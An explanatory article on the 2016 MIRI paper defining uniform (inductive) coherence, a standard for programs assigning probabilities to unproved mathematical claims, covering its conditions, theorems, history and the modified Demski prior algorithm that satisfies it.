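# Uniform coherence: a 2016 standard for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims

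## The problem: probabilities for claims that have not been computed

Uniform coherence is a standard for computer programs that assign probabilities to mathematical statements. *Inductive Coherence* (2016), which first appeared under the title "Uniform Coherence", defined the standard and proved that a program can meet it. Scott Garrabrant, Benya Fallenstein, Abram Demski and Nate Soares, all of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, wrote the paper. Roughly, a program is uniformly coherent if its probabilities come to respect any logical pattern that a fast procedure can list, such as an endless list of pairs of claims that cannot both be true. This must hold even when the proofs that would confirm the pattern are far out of reach. The program in the paper is much too slow for practical use and is of interest because it shows that the standard can be met.

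Probability theory usually deals with uncertainty about the world, such as what is behind a closed door. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a claim that reasoning or computation alone could settle. A person can have every relevant fact and still be uncertain in this way, because working out the answer would take too long. MIRI's announcement of the paper, *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems*, gives an example. Someone has a dataset to sort and can use either of two standard programs, quicksort or mergesort. Quicksort is usually faster, though not on every dataset. Running both programs and comparing the times would show which is faster on this one, but by then the dataset would already be sorted and the answer would be useless. The person wants a probability, say 0.8, that quicksort is faster, and wants one that takes less time to find than the answer does.

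People already assign probabilities to claims they have not computed. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016), a post on the mathematics blog The n-Category Café, gives the example of number theorists, who use the Cohen–Lenstra heuristics to put probabilities on statements about particular number systems too complicated to analyse directly. Garrabrant and colleagues start with examples from computing, such as numerical methods that estimate the uncertainty in their own calculations and procedures that estimate which simulations are worth running before running them. A general principle that separates reasonable probabilities from unreasonable ones is harder to find.

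### Theorems and coherence

The paper approaches the question through formal logic. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) gave a practical reason for this: logicians already have many tools for stating exact claims about programs, so one can write the claims in a formal language and then look for a way to assign them probabilities.

A sentence here is a string of symbols that makes a definite claim, such as that a certain program halts and prints 7. A theory T is a fixed set of axioms. T proves a sentence if a finite chain of machine-checkable steps leads from the axioms to that sentence, and the sentences T proves are its theorems. T refutes a sentence if it proves the sentence's negation. The paper requires T to be consistent and strong enough to describe computations. Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, is one such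 theory. Gödel showed in 1931 that theories like this have undecidable sentences, which they neither prove nor refute.

Now let $P$ be a function that gives every sentence a probability between 0 and 1. Writing $\neg\phi$ for "not $\phi$" and $\phi \lor \psi$ for "$\phi$ or $\psi$", $P$ is coherent with respect to T if it meets two conditions:

1. $P(\phi) = 1$ whenever $\phi$ is a theorem of T.
2. $P(\phi \lor \psi) = P(\phi) + P(\psi)$ whenever T proves that $\phi$ and $\psi$ are not both true.

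(The first version of the paper listed three conditions. The final version has these two, although the sentence that introduces them still promises three.)

Other familiar rules follow. A sentence and its negation exclude each other, and T proves that one of them holds, so $P(\phi) + P(\neg\phi) = 1$. If T proves $\phi$ and $\psi$ equivalent, then $\phi$ and $\neg\psi$ exclude each other and T proves $\phi \lor \neg\psi$, so $P(\phi) + P(\neg\psi) = 1$ and therefore $P(\phi) = P(\psi)$. Every theorem of T is provably equivalent to $1 + 1 = 2$, so a coherent reasoner must be exactly as sure of every theorem, however hard to prove, as of that sum. I. J. Good recognised this difficulty in 1950.

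Under coherence, only undecidable sentences can have probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. This follows from a result that Haim Gaifman published in 1964 about the complete consistent extensions of T. Each such extension adds a yes or no answer to every question T leaves open, without creating a contradiction, and there are infinitely many of them. Gaifman showed that every coherent $P$ amounts to a weighted mixture of these extensions: $P(\phi)$ is the total weight of the extensions in which $\phi$ is true. If the extensions that contain an undecidable sentence carry 30% of the weight, that sentence has probability 0.3. A theorem belongs to every extension, so its probability is 1 however the weight is distributed.

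T can prove or refute any claim about what a halting program outputs. Suppose a program stops after a million steps and prints 7. The record of those steps is finite and T can verify each one, so the record is in effect a proof that the program prints 7. Every coherent $P$ must therefore give probability 1 to "this program prints 7" and 0 to "this program prints 8". In the sorting example, both programs halt on the dataset, so T either proves or refutes the claim that quicksort takes fewer steps, and a coherent $P$ must give it probability 1 or 0, not 0.8. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a coherent distribution as what a reasoner might arrive at after thinking forever. For a theory like PA, no program can compute a coherent distribution, because no program can reliably tell theorems from refutable sentences.

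Soares had put the point more strongly when he announced the paper, writing that the axioms of probability theory themselves force a probability of 0 or 1 onto anything one could deduce in principle. A reviewer objected in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), which Open Philanthropy gathered while deciding whether to fund MIRI, that coherent distributions have this property but probability distributions in general need not. Soares agreed. Anyone can label one variable "φ" and another "not φ" and leave the two uncorrelated, because the labels don't constrain the probabilities, but the resulting distribution is useless for reasoning about logic. The problem is to find a condition weaker than coherence that still makes a distribution useful for such reasoning.

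### Why convergence is not enough

Even if no program can compute a coherent distribution, a program might still get ever closer to one. An approximation scheme is a program $M$ that takes a stage number $n$ and a sentence $\phi$ and outputs a rational number $M_n(\phi)$ between 0 and 1. One can think of $n$ as the time allowed for computation. The scheme is coherent in the limit if, for each fixed $\phi$, the values $M_1(\phi), M_2(\phi), M_3(\phi), \dots$ converge to some $P(\phi)$, and these limits form a coherent distribution. Demski proposed studying such programs in 2012 and described one.

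Unlike a coherent distribution, an approximation scheme can be unsure about the two sorting programs at any finite stage. But coherence in the limit does not constrain any finite stage. Garrabrant and colleagues observe that a scheme could give a claim about a computation arbitrary values until it had run the computation, switch to 1 or 0 from then on, and still have the right limit.

Schemes with this flaw are easy to build. We can alter any scheme that is coherent in the limit so that, at stage $n$, it gives probability 0.99 to every sentence of more than $\log\log n$ symbols. This length limit rises very slowly, but it eventually passes the length of any given sentence, and from then on that sentence gets its original probabilities. The altered scheme therefore has the same limits as the original, so it is also coherent in the limit. Until the length limit passes them, however, it gives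 0.99 both to the claim that quicksort is faster on the dataset and to the claim that mergesort is, long after it could have run both programs.

One possible repair is to require certainty about theorems with short proofs. Demski required that, at stage $n$, every theorem with a proof of length $n$ or less get probability 1. This rules out the altered scheme but does little for the person with the dataset. The obvious proof of a claim about a computation is the record of the computation itself, so the requirement usually starts to apply at about the time when one could have run the program. Until then, any value is acceptable. An older line of work in philosophy, including Ian Hacking's in 1967, has the same gap. It lets a reasoner disregard an implication until someone has proved it, but does not specify which probabilities the reasoner should hold in the meantime.

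It is often possible to assign sensible probabilities to claims before computing whether they are true. MIRI gives the example of two claims about the same long-running program, that it outputs an odd number and that it outputs an even number. We can see that these exclude each other without running the program, so a good reasoner should give them probabilities that add up to at most 1 well before the output is known.

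### Harder questions at every stage

In 2015, Garrabrant introduced *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a series of posts on an online research forum, by observing that the common approaches all retain some logical omniscience, meaning automatic knowledge of everything that follows from what one knows. Some researchers assume omniscience outright and study only the sentences that the axioms leave undecided. Others assume it for a finite set of sentences or rules of deduction. The assumption is attractive because it makes a system predictable enough to prove theorems about. Garrabrant instead proposed letting a program that assigns probabilities run forever, and proving results about whether its probabilities eventually become good.

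Any program that searches through all possible proofs will eventually assign the correct probability, 1 or 0, to every sentence that T can decide, so testing it on individual sentences doesn't measure how it assigns probabilities before it finds a proof. Garrabrant's solution was to judge the program on an infinite sequence of sentences that get harder as it gets more time.

Garrabrant illustrated this with the digits of π. At stage $n$, a program assigns a probability to the claim that the digit $n{\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow}n$ places along is a 5. (The arrows denote an operation that grows vastly faster than exponentiation. At $n = 3$ the number is already far too large to write out.) Garrabrant asked whether these probabilities converge to 1/10 as $n$ grows, rather than whether the program quickly assigns 1/10 to the claim about a single very remote digit. The program gets more time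 at each stage, but the position of the digit grows so much faster that the program never has enough time to compute it.

For an approximation scheme, coherence in the limit concerns the values $M_1(\phi), M_2(\phi), M_3(\phi), \dots$, where the sentence is fixed as the time grows, while Garrabrant's test concerns $M_1(\phi_1), M_2(\phi_2), M_3(\phi_3), \dots$, where the sentence changes too. The scheme with the 0.99s passes when the sentence is fixed but fails when it changes. In an endless sequence of ever larger datasets, the two claims about the nth dataset are still over the length limit at every stage $n$, so the scheme assigns 0.99 to each of them. Uniform coherence consists of three conditions on values of the form $M_n(\phi_n)$. They concern logical relations between sentences, such as mutual exclusion, and not frequencies like the one in ten for digits of π.

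### From forum posts to paper

Garrabrant's *History of the Development of Logical Induction* dates the idea of uniform coherence to July 2015, at MIRI's first summer fellows program. By then he had one algorithm that did well on sentences whose truth values look random and another, Demski's, whose probabilities converged to a coherent distribution. He wanted a single algorithm that did both, and he made uniform coherence a subgoal. When he introduced the term on the forum, in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, he explained that the limiting process should respect relations between sentences, in addition to the limits being coherent.

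In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, Garrabrant (2015) published a first definition on 14 August, warning that it might be a bad one. He soon replaced it with a more general version and posed as an open question whether any program could satisfy it. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* lists a post of 23 August with a proof that a modified form of Demski's program meets the definition. Garrabrant credits the result primarily to Fallenstein.

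Garrabrant was writing the work up by December 2015. The four authors posted the paper to the preprint server arXiv on 18 April 2016 and revised it in July and again on 7 October. The new title almost certainly came with the July revision. MIRI (2016) still listed the paper as "Uniform Coherence" in its May newsletter, but by September Soares was calling "uniform coherence" a "deprecated name" for the same property, now called inductive coherence. He didn't explain the change, and MIRI didn't explain it either in the note it later added to its announcement.

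## The definition and what follows from it

Uniform coherence applies only to sequences of sentences that are easy to write down, even if they are hard to prove. Suppose a very slow program $f$ outputs 0 or 1 for every whole number $n$. For each $n$, T proves either "$f(n) = 0$" or "$f(n) = 1$", because the record of the run is a proof. A list of the true claim for each $n$ would therefore contain only theorems, but nobody could write it without running $f$. Without the restriction, the standard would require high probabilities for every claim on this list, which would in effect require knowing $f$'s outputs.

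*Uniform Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) calls a sequence of sentences $\phi_1, \phi_2, \phi_3, \dots$ quickly computable if one program prints them all in order and reaches $\phi_n$ in time polynomial in $n$, which is roughly a fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$ steps. The sequence "$f(1) = 0$", "$f(2) = 0$", "$f(3) = 0$", … is quickly computable however slow $f$ is to compute, because the program only has to copy the same text and change the number, but some of these claims may be false. The list of true claims about $f$ is not quickly computable if $f$ is slow enough.

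### The three conditions

Let $\bot$ stand for a fixed contradiction, such as $0 = 1$. An approximation scheme $M$ is uniformly coherent with respect to T if it meets three conditions:

1. $\lim_{n\to\infty} M_n(\bot) = 0$. The probability of the contradiction tends to 0.
2. $\lim_{n\to\infty} M_n(\phi_n)$ exists whenever $\{\phi_n\}$ is quickly computable and T proves $\phi_n \to \phi_{n+1}$ for every $n$. If each sentence implies the next, the probabilities settle down to some value.
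3. $\lim_{n\to\infty} \big(M_n(\phi_n) + M_n(\psi_n) + M_n(\chi_n)\big) = 1$ whenever $\{\phi_n\}$, $\{\psi_n\}$ and $\{\chi_n\}$ are quickly computable and, for every $n$, T proves that exactly one of $\phi_n$, $\psi_n$ and $\chi_n$ is true.

If T proves that exactly one of a set of sentences is true, those sentences form a partition of truth. Most of what follows depends on condition 3.

The paper's example is a program $f$ that, on each input, outputs 0, outputs 1 or loops forever. For each $n$ there are three claims: that $f(n) = 0$, that $f(n) = 1$, and that neither holds. T proves that exactly one of them is true without running $f$, even when $f$ loops on input $n$ and T has no proof that it does. A program can quickly print all three sequences of claims, so by condition 3 their probabilities at stage $n$ add up to nearly 1 once $n$ is large. The probabilities of "$f(n) = 0$" and "$f(n)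 = 1$" can therefore add up to more than 1 only by an amount that goes to 0 as $n$ grows. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, call this kind of goal approximate coherence, and cite uniform coherence as one proposal for it alongside Hacking's from 1967.

The number $n$ counts stages, not running time. The definition allows $M$ to take exponential time or longer to compute $M_n(\phi)$ for a single sentence $\phi$. However slow $M$ is, it cannot meet the conditions just by running every program it has to assess, because some programs take longer on input $n$ than $M$ takes at stage $n$, and the conditions cover claims about those programs too.

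All three conditions concern limits, so they allow any values during the first million stages. The definition sets no bound on how many stages it takes for the probabilities to get close to their limits, and the number can differ from one sequence to another. One of Open Philanthropy's reviewers objected that a uniformly coherent system could be certain of something it had not proved, as long as more computation would eventually correct it.

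### A scheme that fails

A variant of the scheme with the 0.99s shows exactly which conditions such a scheme breaks. The variant can be built from any scheme that is coherent in the limit, by changing the probability at stage $n$ to 0 for every sentence of more than $\log_2 \log_2 n$ symbols. The altered scheme is still coherent in the limit, as the scheme with the 0.99s is.

The sentences "$1 = 1$", "$2 = 2$", "$3 = 3$" and so on, with the numbers written in binary, are about the easiest theorems there are, and a program can print them quickly. But writing $n$ takes more than $\log_2 n$ binary digits, so from stage 2 onwards "$n = n$" is over the limit at stage $n$, and the scheme gives it probability 0. At $n = 65{,}536$, for instance, the number alone takes 17 digits and the limit is 4 symbols.

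This breaks condition 3. Exactly one of the three sentences "$n = n$", $\bot$ and $\bot$ is true (condition 3 allows repeats), but the sum of their probabilities tends to 0. The scheme also breaks condition 2. In the sequence with "$1 = 1$" at every odd place and "$n = n$" at every even place, all the sentences are theorems, so each implies the next, but the probabilities alternate between values near 1 and values near 0.

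The scheme eventually treats each of these sentences properly, but it does so for "$n = n$" only after stage $2^n$, when the sequence has already reached vastly larger numbers. Coherence in the limit permits this because the delay can differ from sentence to sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues describe uniform coherence as requiring a uniform bound, meaning that for a quickly computable sequence of theorems, there must be some stage $N$ after which every $\phi_n$ has a probability close to 1 at stage $n$.

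### Equivalent sentences, theorems and partitions

The paper derives five theorems from the three conditions. The proofs are short, and most of them consist of choosing the right partitions of truth and applying condition 3.

Theorem 1 concerns equivalent sentences. Suppose $\{\phi_n\}$ and $\{\psi_n\}$ are quickly computable and T proves $\phi_n$ equivalent to $\psi_n$ for every $n$. Then

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} \big(M_n(\phi_n) - M_n(\psi_n)\big) = 0.$$

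Exactly one of $\phi_n$, $\neg\phi_n$ and $\bot$ is true. Since $\psi_n$ is true exactly when $\phi_n$ is, exactly one of $\psi_n$, $\neg\phi_n$ and $\bot$ is also true. By condition 3, the probabilities in each group add up to 1 in the limit, and subtracting one sum from the other shows that the difference between the probabilities of $\phi_n$ and $\psi_n$ tends to 0. A coherent distribution must give equivalent sentences exactly the same probability. A uniformly coherent scheme only has to bring the two probabilities together as $n$ grows, but it must do this even if the lengths of the shortest proofs of equivalence grow faster than exponentially.

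By Theorem 2, if $\{\phi_n\}$ is a quickly computable sequence of theorems, then $M_n(\phi_n)$ tends to 1. This is because exactly one sentence in the triple $\phi_n$, $\bot$, $\bot$ is true, so the three probabilities add up to 1 in the limit, and the probability of $\bot$ tends to 0 by condition 1.

The program that prints the sentences does not have to check that they are theorems, which makes this condition stronger than it may look. Suppose $f$ halts on every input. T can then prove each claim "$f(n)$ halts" from the record of the run, even if T cannot prove that $f$ always halts. These claims are easy to print, so $M_n$ must give "$f(n)$ halts" a probability that tends to 1, however long the runs take. If $f$ also outputs 0 every time, the same holds for "$f(n) = 0$". If its outputs mix 0s and 1s, Theorem 2 applies to neither "$f(n) = 0$" nor "$f(n) = 1$", although their probabilities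 must still add up to 1 in the limit.

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* gives an example about PA itself. The nth claim is that no proof in PA up to a certain length yields a contradiction, where the length grows with $n$. PA proves every one of these claims, since there are only finitely many proofs of each length to check, so the probability of the nth claim tends to 1 as $n$ grows. But the probability of the single statement that all the claims are true may stay below 1. Someone drew this distinction in reply to a commenter who had at first taken the example to mean that a uniformly coherent scheme must come to believe every true sentence, which would be impossible. The single statement amounts to the claim that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove, by Gödel's work, so Theorem 2 does not apply to it.

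Condition 3 mentions only partitions into three, but this is enough to handle partitions of any fixed size $k$ (Theorem 3). For four sentences $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ of which exactly one is true, we can form three smaller partitions:

- $a$, $b$ and $c \lor d$
- $c$, $d$ and $\neg(c \lor d)$
- $c \lor d$, $\neg(c \lor d)$ and $\bot$

The probabilities in each group add up to 1 in the limit. If we add the totals for the first two groups and subtract the total for the third, every term involving $c \lor d$ cancels. Since $\bot$ contributes nothing, the probabilities of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ add up to $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. The same step takes us from four sentences to five, and so on.

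One of Open Philanthropy's reviewers said that any theory of this kind should at least make the probabilities of the ten possible values for a remote digit of π add up to 1. Theorem 3 guarantees this in the limit, even for the digit $n{\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow}n$ places along, because the claims about that digit take little time to write. It does not guarantee that each value gets a probability near one in ten.

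Partitions also give the implication rule that MIRI used to explain the idea: if one claim implies another, the second should be at least as probable. Suppose T proves $\phi_n \to \psi_n$ for every $n$, and both sequences are quickly computable. Then exactly one of $\phi_n$, $\neg\psi_n$ and "$\psi_n$ but not $\phi_n$" is true, so the probabilities of $\phi_n$ and $\neg\psi_n$ add up to at most 1 in the limit. The probabilities of $\psi_n$ and $\neg\psi_n$ add up to 1 in the limit, so any amount by which $M_n(\phi_n)$ exceeds $M_n(\psi_n)$ tends to 0.

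### An endless list of exclusive claims

Let $\phi_n$ be the claim that $n$ is the smallest input on which $f$ outputs 1. At most one number can be the smallest, so T proves that no two of these claims are both true. In a coherent distribution, the probabilities of all the claims add up to at most 1, so they tend to 0 as $n$ grows. Theorem 4 is the corresponding result for uniform coherence. If $\{\phi_n\}$ is quickly computable and T proves that its sentences are mutually exclusive, then $M_n(\phi_n)$ tends to 0.

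For the proof, let $\psi_n$ be the sentence $\phi_1 \lor \phi_2 \lor \dots \lor \phi_n$. In the example, $\psi_n$ amounts to the claim that $f$ outputs 1 on some input up to $n$. Each $\psi_n$ implies the next, so by condition 2 $M_n(\psi_n)$ converges to some number $p$. It follows that $M_n(\neg\psi_n)$ converges to $1 - p$. Exactly one of $\psi_{n-1}$, $\phi_n$ and $\neg\psi_n$ is true, so by condition 3

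$$M_n(\psi_{n-1}) + M_n(\phi_n) + M_n(\neg\psi_n) \to 1.$$

The next step in the printed proof is to conclude from this that $M_n(\phi_n)$ tends to 0. The conclusion is correct, but it requires $M_n(\psi_{n-1})$ to converge to $p$ too, and the proof doesn't show that. We know that $M_{n-1}(\psi_{n-1})$ converges to $p$, but this is the probability of $\psi_{n-1}$ one stage earlier. Applying condition 2 to the shifted sequence $\psi_0, \psi_1, \psi_2, \dots$ (with $\bot$ for $\psi_0$) shows that $M_n(\psi_{n-1})$ converges to some number $q$, but nothing so far rules out $q < p$.

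Suppose a scheme gives probability 1/2 to $\phi_n$ at each stage $n$ and 0 to every other claim on the list. At every stage, $\psi_n$ has probability 1/2 and $\psi_{n-1}$ has probability 0, so the two sequences of probabilities converge to $p = 1/2$ and $q = 0$. The sum above is $0 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 1$, as required, even though $M_n(\phi_n)$ stays at 1/2 forever.

We can close the gap by applying condition 2 once more, to the sequence that has $\psi_n$ at even places and $\psi_{n-1}$ at odd places. From the second place on, it is $\psi_2, \psi_2, \psi_4, \psi_4, \psi_6, \psi_6, \dots$, so each sentence still implies the next, and a program can print it quickly. Its probabilities must therefore converge. For even $n$ the probability is $M_n(\psi_n)$, which tends to $p$, and for odd $n$ it is $M_n(\psi_{n-1})$, which tends to $q$. A sequence can have only one limit, so $p = q$, and $M_n(\phi_n)$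 tends to 0. In the imaginary scheme, the probabilities of this sequence would alternate between 1/2 and 0, which violates condition 2.

This also partly answers another of Open Philanthropy's reviewers, who accepted that the probability of a fixed sentence should converge but saw no reason to care about sequences in which each sentence implies the next. Condition 3 compares probabilities within a single stage, so without condition 2, a scheme could satisfy it while moving probability 1/2 from one claim to the next in a series of mutually exclusive claims at every stage.

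### Why uniform coherence includes coherence in the limit

The three conditions refer only to sequences that a program can print in polynomial time, but they still constrain the probability of every individual sentence, because a sequence may repeat one sentence $\phi$ forever. A program that ignores $n$ and always prints $\phi$ is fast enough. Garrabrant and colleagues use this to prove that every uniformly coherent scheme is coherent in the limit (Theorem 5).

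Since $\phi$ implies itself, condition 2 ensures that $M_n(\phi)$ converges to some number $P(\phi)$. If $\phi$ is a theorem, $P(\phi) = 1$ by Theorem 2. Now suppose T proves that $\phi$ and $\psi$ are not both true. Then $\phi$, $\psi$ and $\neg(\phi \lor \psi)$ form a partition of truth, and so do $\phi \lor \psi$, $\neg(\phi \lor \psi)$ and $\bot$. The probabilities in each group add up to 1 in the limit, so $P(\phi \lor \psi) = P(\phi) + P(\psi)$, as coherence requires.

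The probabilities in a uniformly coherent scheme therefore end up consistent with every logical relation between fixed sentences, whether or not the relation belongs to a pattern that a fast program can list. The converse is false, and the scheme that gives "$n = n$" probability 0 is a counterexample.

### The two definitions of August 2015

Garrabrant's definition of 14 August 2015 had the same basic requirements for implications and partitions, but it had no separate stage number and defined fast patterns differently. Every sentence had a code number, and a program received the number $N$ and returned one probability for the $N$th sentence, so each sentence got a single, final probability. A fast pattern was an increasing sequence of code numbers for which some machine could decide, within a fixed time bound, whether a given number belonged to the sequence. *Asymptotic logical uncertainty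 connection to random logical extensions*, an earlier post in the series, describes how to see the probability of $\psi$ develop despite the single answer per sentence. One asks about $\neg\neg\psi$, then $\neg\neg\neg\neg\psi$, and so on, which all mean the same as $\psi$ but have ever larger code numbers.

Garrabrant replaced this definition within about two weeks. In the new definition, a program assigns probabilities in successive stages, as in the paper, and a pattern is any machine that prints an endless list of sentences, at any speed. At stage $t$, the conditions apply to the last sentence the machine has finished by its own step $t$. If the machine takes a thousand steps to print its next sentence, the conditions apply to the current one for a thousand stages.

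He gave two reasons for preferring this version. The time a program could spend on a sentence no longer depended on the sentence's code number. The definition also no longer needed a special class of fast patterns, because a pattern that takes longer to print leaves the program more time to respond to it.

The paper brought back the term "quickly computable", now for sequences that a program can print in polynomial time. Its definition is closer to the replacement definition than it looks. Any scheme that meets the paper's conditions also meets the replacement's, because listing a machine's latest finished sentence at steps 1, 2, 3 and so on gives a quickly computable sequence. Conversely, a scheme that meets the replacement's conditions can be made to meet the paper's by having it skip ahead, so that at stage $n$ it gives the probabilities it would have given at stage $2^n$. This works because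 $2^n$ eventually exceeds any fixed power of $n$, so a machine has time to print the $n$th sentence of any quickly computable sequence by step $2^n$.

The change of setting probably also explains the missing step in Theorem 4. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* already gives the same proof for the August 14 definition, where the step needs no argument. Under that definition, each sentence has only one probability, so the sequence of probabilities for $\psi_{n-1}$ is the sequence for $\psi_n$ shifted by one place and must have the same limit. The step does need an argument once a sentence can have a different probability at each stage.

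## The algorithm that meets the definition

An older algorithm of Demski's, with one change, meets all three conditions. The proof of this is mainly Fallenstein's and came out of discussions with Garrabrant and their colleague Jessica Taylor.

### Building a theory from random sentences

*Logical Prior Probability* (Demski, 2012) describes how to build a logical theory out of random sentences. A simple random grammar produces the sentences symbol by symbol, so short sentences tend to come up more often than long ones. The process draws a sentence, adds it to a list if it is consistent with the sentences already there, discards it otherwise, and repeats this forever. The probability of $\phi$ is the chance that $\phi$ ends up on the list. Demski started from an empty list, but the process works the same way if the list starts with the axioms of T.

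A theorem of T is consistent with anything the list can contain, so it joins the list the first time it comes up, and its probability is 1. If T leaves $\phi$ undecided, the outcome depends on the order of the draws. If $\phi$ comes up first, it joins, and $\neg\phi$ can never join. The list always ends up containing one of the two, because if it refutes $\phi$, $\neg\phi$ follows from it and will join the next time it comes up. The finished list is therefore a complete consistent extension of T, and by Gaifman's result the probabilities are coherent.

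No program can carry out this process exactly, because no program can always tell whether a list is consistent. After each draw, Demski's approximation searches the list for a contradiction for a limited time $t$. If it finds one, it removes the latest sentence. Once $\phi$ or $\neg\phi$ has joined the list, it records which, increases $t$ by one and starts a new list. The fraction of lists that contain $\phi$ tends to the probability of $\phi$.

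Demski saw some promise in how this approximation handles claims whose proofs are too long to find. It treats a general claim of this kind like any unproved hypothesis, so the claim's probability tends to rise as more of its instances turn out to be true. He said he could not make this precise without further assumptions about the approximation.

### From sentences to programs

In 2014, Fallenstein, Demski and Garrabrant changed the process to draw random programs instead of random sentences. Each program prints a list of sentences, possibly infinite, and the process accepts or rejects the whole list at once. In *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, Appel says the key advance is that the process can give positive probability to some infinite lists of sentences, such as the axioms of PA.

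People often asked Garrabrant why this made any difference. If a program $Q$ prints an endless list of sentences, Demski's original process could, in a suitable language, draw the single sentence "every sentence that $Q$ prints is true", which seems to have the same effect.

Garrabrant's answer is that the original process can block $Q$ even when all of $Q$'s sentences are theorems. The process might first draw "not every sentence that $Q$ prints is true". This sentence is false, but it can be consistent with T, because T may prove each of $Q$'s sentences separately without proving that all of them are true. Once the sentence is on the list, the process can never add "every sentence that $Q$ prints is true".

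In the modified process, a program can print the same false claim, but the claim does not block $Q$ itself. A proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of $Q$'s sentences, all of them theorems, and adding theorems to a list that is consistent with T cannot make it inconsistent. The process therefore accepts $Q$ whenever it comes up, and all of $Q$'s sentences join the list together, including those whose proofs are far too long to find. The original process also gives each of these sentences probability 1 in the end, but the modification lets an approximation give them high probabilities early.

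### The ideal process

Garrabrant and colleagues first define the process ignoring whether a program could carry it out. They fix a universal machine $U$, which can run any program, and feed it endless strings of random bits. The first bits of each string encode a program and the rest serve as its data. The list $T^*$ starts out as $T$. For each string in turn, Algorithm 1 adds all of $U$'s output to $T^*$ if the result is consistent, and otherwise discards that output. $P^*(\phi)$, the modified Demski prior, is the probability that $\phi$ ends up in $T^*$.

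If a program's code $w$ is $|w|$ bits long, a random string starts with $w$ with probability $2^{-|w|}$, so simple programs come up more often than complicated ones. This also sets a minimum for the probability of any sentence $\phi$ that T does not refute. Let $w$ be a program that prints only $\phi$. With probability $2^{-|w|}$ the very first string starts with $w$, and $\phi$ joins the list before anything else can block it. Hence

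$$P^*(\phi) \ge 2^{-|w|}.$$

For example, a 20-bit program guarantees its sentence a probability of about one in a million. With probability 1, every such program comes up repeatedly, so $T^*$ is complete for the same reason as Demski's list, and $P^*$ is coherent.

### The computable version

Algorithm 2 puts a limit on everything in Algorithm 1. At stage $n$ it does the following:

1. It starts a list with the first $n$ axioms of T.
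2. It takes $2^n$ random strings of $2^n$ bits each, runs $U$ on each string for $2^n$ steps, and collects the sentences printed in that time.
3. It goes through the strings in order and adds each one's sentences to the list if the enlarged list passes a check called $\mathrm{Con}_n$.

$M^*_n(\phi)$ is the probability that $\phi$ is on the list at the end. The program computes this probability exactly by going through every possible choice of bits, so the output of $M^*$ is not random.

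$\mathrm{Con}_n$ applies two tests. The first rejects a set of sentences if a proof of length $2^n$ or less derives a contradiction from it. This test alone could keep both a sentence $\phi$ and its negation off the list forever. At stage 10, for example, the limit is 1,024 symbols. Suppose that adding $\phi$ to the list leads to a contradiction in 900 symbols, and so does adding $\neg\phi$. Together these two proofs show that the list was already inconsistent, but the combined proof is about 1,800 symbols long, so the list passes. The test would then reject both $\phi$ and $\neg\phi$ whenever they came up.

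The second test closes this gap. It rejects a set if, for some sentence $\phi$ of length at most $2^n$, $\mathrm{Con}_n$ rejects both the set with $\phi$ added and the set with $\neg\phi$ added. It also rejects any set that has a subset with this defect, so adding sentences to a rejected set never makes it acceptable. Both tests reject only inconsistent sets.

The paper writes $\mathrm{Con}_n$ as a program that calls itself and, if run as written, can never accept a set such as $\{\phi\}$. To check $\{\phi\}$, it takes the empty subset, adds $\phi$, and then has to check $\{\phi\}$ again. To avoid this loop, we first mark every set with a short contradiction as rejected. We then mark every set that the second test rejects given the marks so far, and repeat this step until no new marks appear. The procedure ends because only finitely many sentences are short enough to matter.

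### Why the conditions hold

By Theorem 6 of the paper, $M^*$ is uniformly coherent and its limits are the probabilities $P^*$. The proof starts with a quickly computable sequence of theorems $\{\phi_n\}$ and a program $w$ that prints them in order. We can picture all stages sharing one endless supply of random strings, with stage $n$ using the first $2^n$ bits of the first $2^n$ strings.

The first step is to show that some random string starts with $w$. If $w$ is 20 bits long, about one random string in a million starts with it. Stage 20 uses about a million strings, so the chance that at least one of them starts with $w$ is about 63%. At stage 23, the chance is 99.97%. A program that prints $\phi_n$ in polynomial time will do so within $2^n$ steps once $n$ is large.

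The second step is to show that $\mathrm{Con}_n$ accepts the sentences of $w$. They are theorems, so they cannot contradict a consistent list, but an earlier program may have put a refutable sentence on the list before $\mathrm{Con}_n$ could detect the problem. Fix a stage $N_0$ by which $w$ has almost certainly come up. Only finitely many strings come before it, so there are only finitely many inconsistent combinations of their programs, and each has a finite proof of contradiction. From some later stage $N_1$ on, $\mathrm{Con}_n$ almost certainly rejects all of these combinations. The list is then consistent when $w$'s turn comes, $\phi_n$ joins it, and $M^*_n(\phi_n)$ tends to 1. (The printed proof considers combinations of the first $2^{N_1}$ strings. It needs the first $2^{N_0}$, because the number of strings has to stay fixed while the time for finding contradictions grows.)

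If some of the sentences are not theorems, a program that prints the whole sequence may be no help, since a single refutable sentence can make $\mathrm{Con}_n$ reject its entire output. The proof instead uses a program that reads $n$ from its data and prints only $\phi_n$. Encoding $n$ takes about $2\log_2 n$ bits. If the program itself takes 20 bits, the expected number of copies among the $2^n$ strings is

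$$2^n \cdot 2^{-20} \cdot 2^{-2\log_2 n} = \frac{2^{n-20}}{n^2}.$$

This is about 1.1 at $n = 30$ and 655 at $n = 40$. A similar program prints only $\neg\phi_n$, so for large $n$ both sentences almost certainly appear.

The paper's Lemma 2 gives $1 - (1 - 2^{1-k}n^{-2})^{2^n}$ as a lower bound on the chance that both programs come up, where $k$ is the length of the longer one. If both programs have length $k$, this is actually the chance that at least one comes up. With $k = 20$ and $n = 30$, the formula gives 0.90, but the chance of getting both is about 0.46. Adding the chances of missing each program corrects the error. The chance that either is missing is at most $2(1 - 2^{-k}n^{-2})^{2^n}$, which also tends to 0, so the conclusion still holds.

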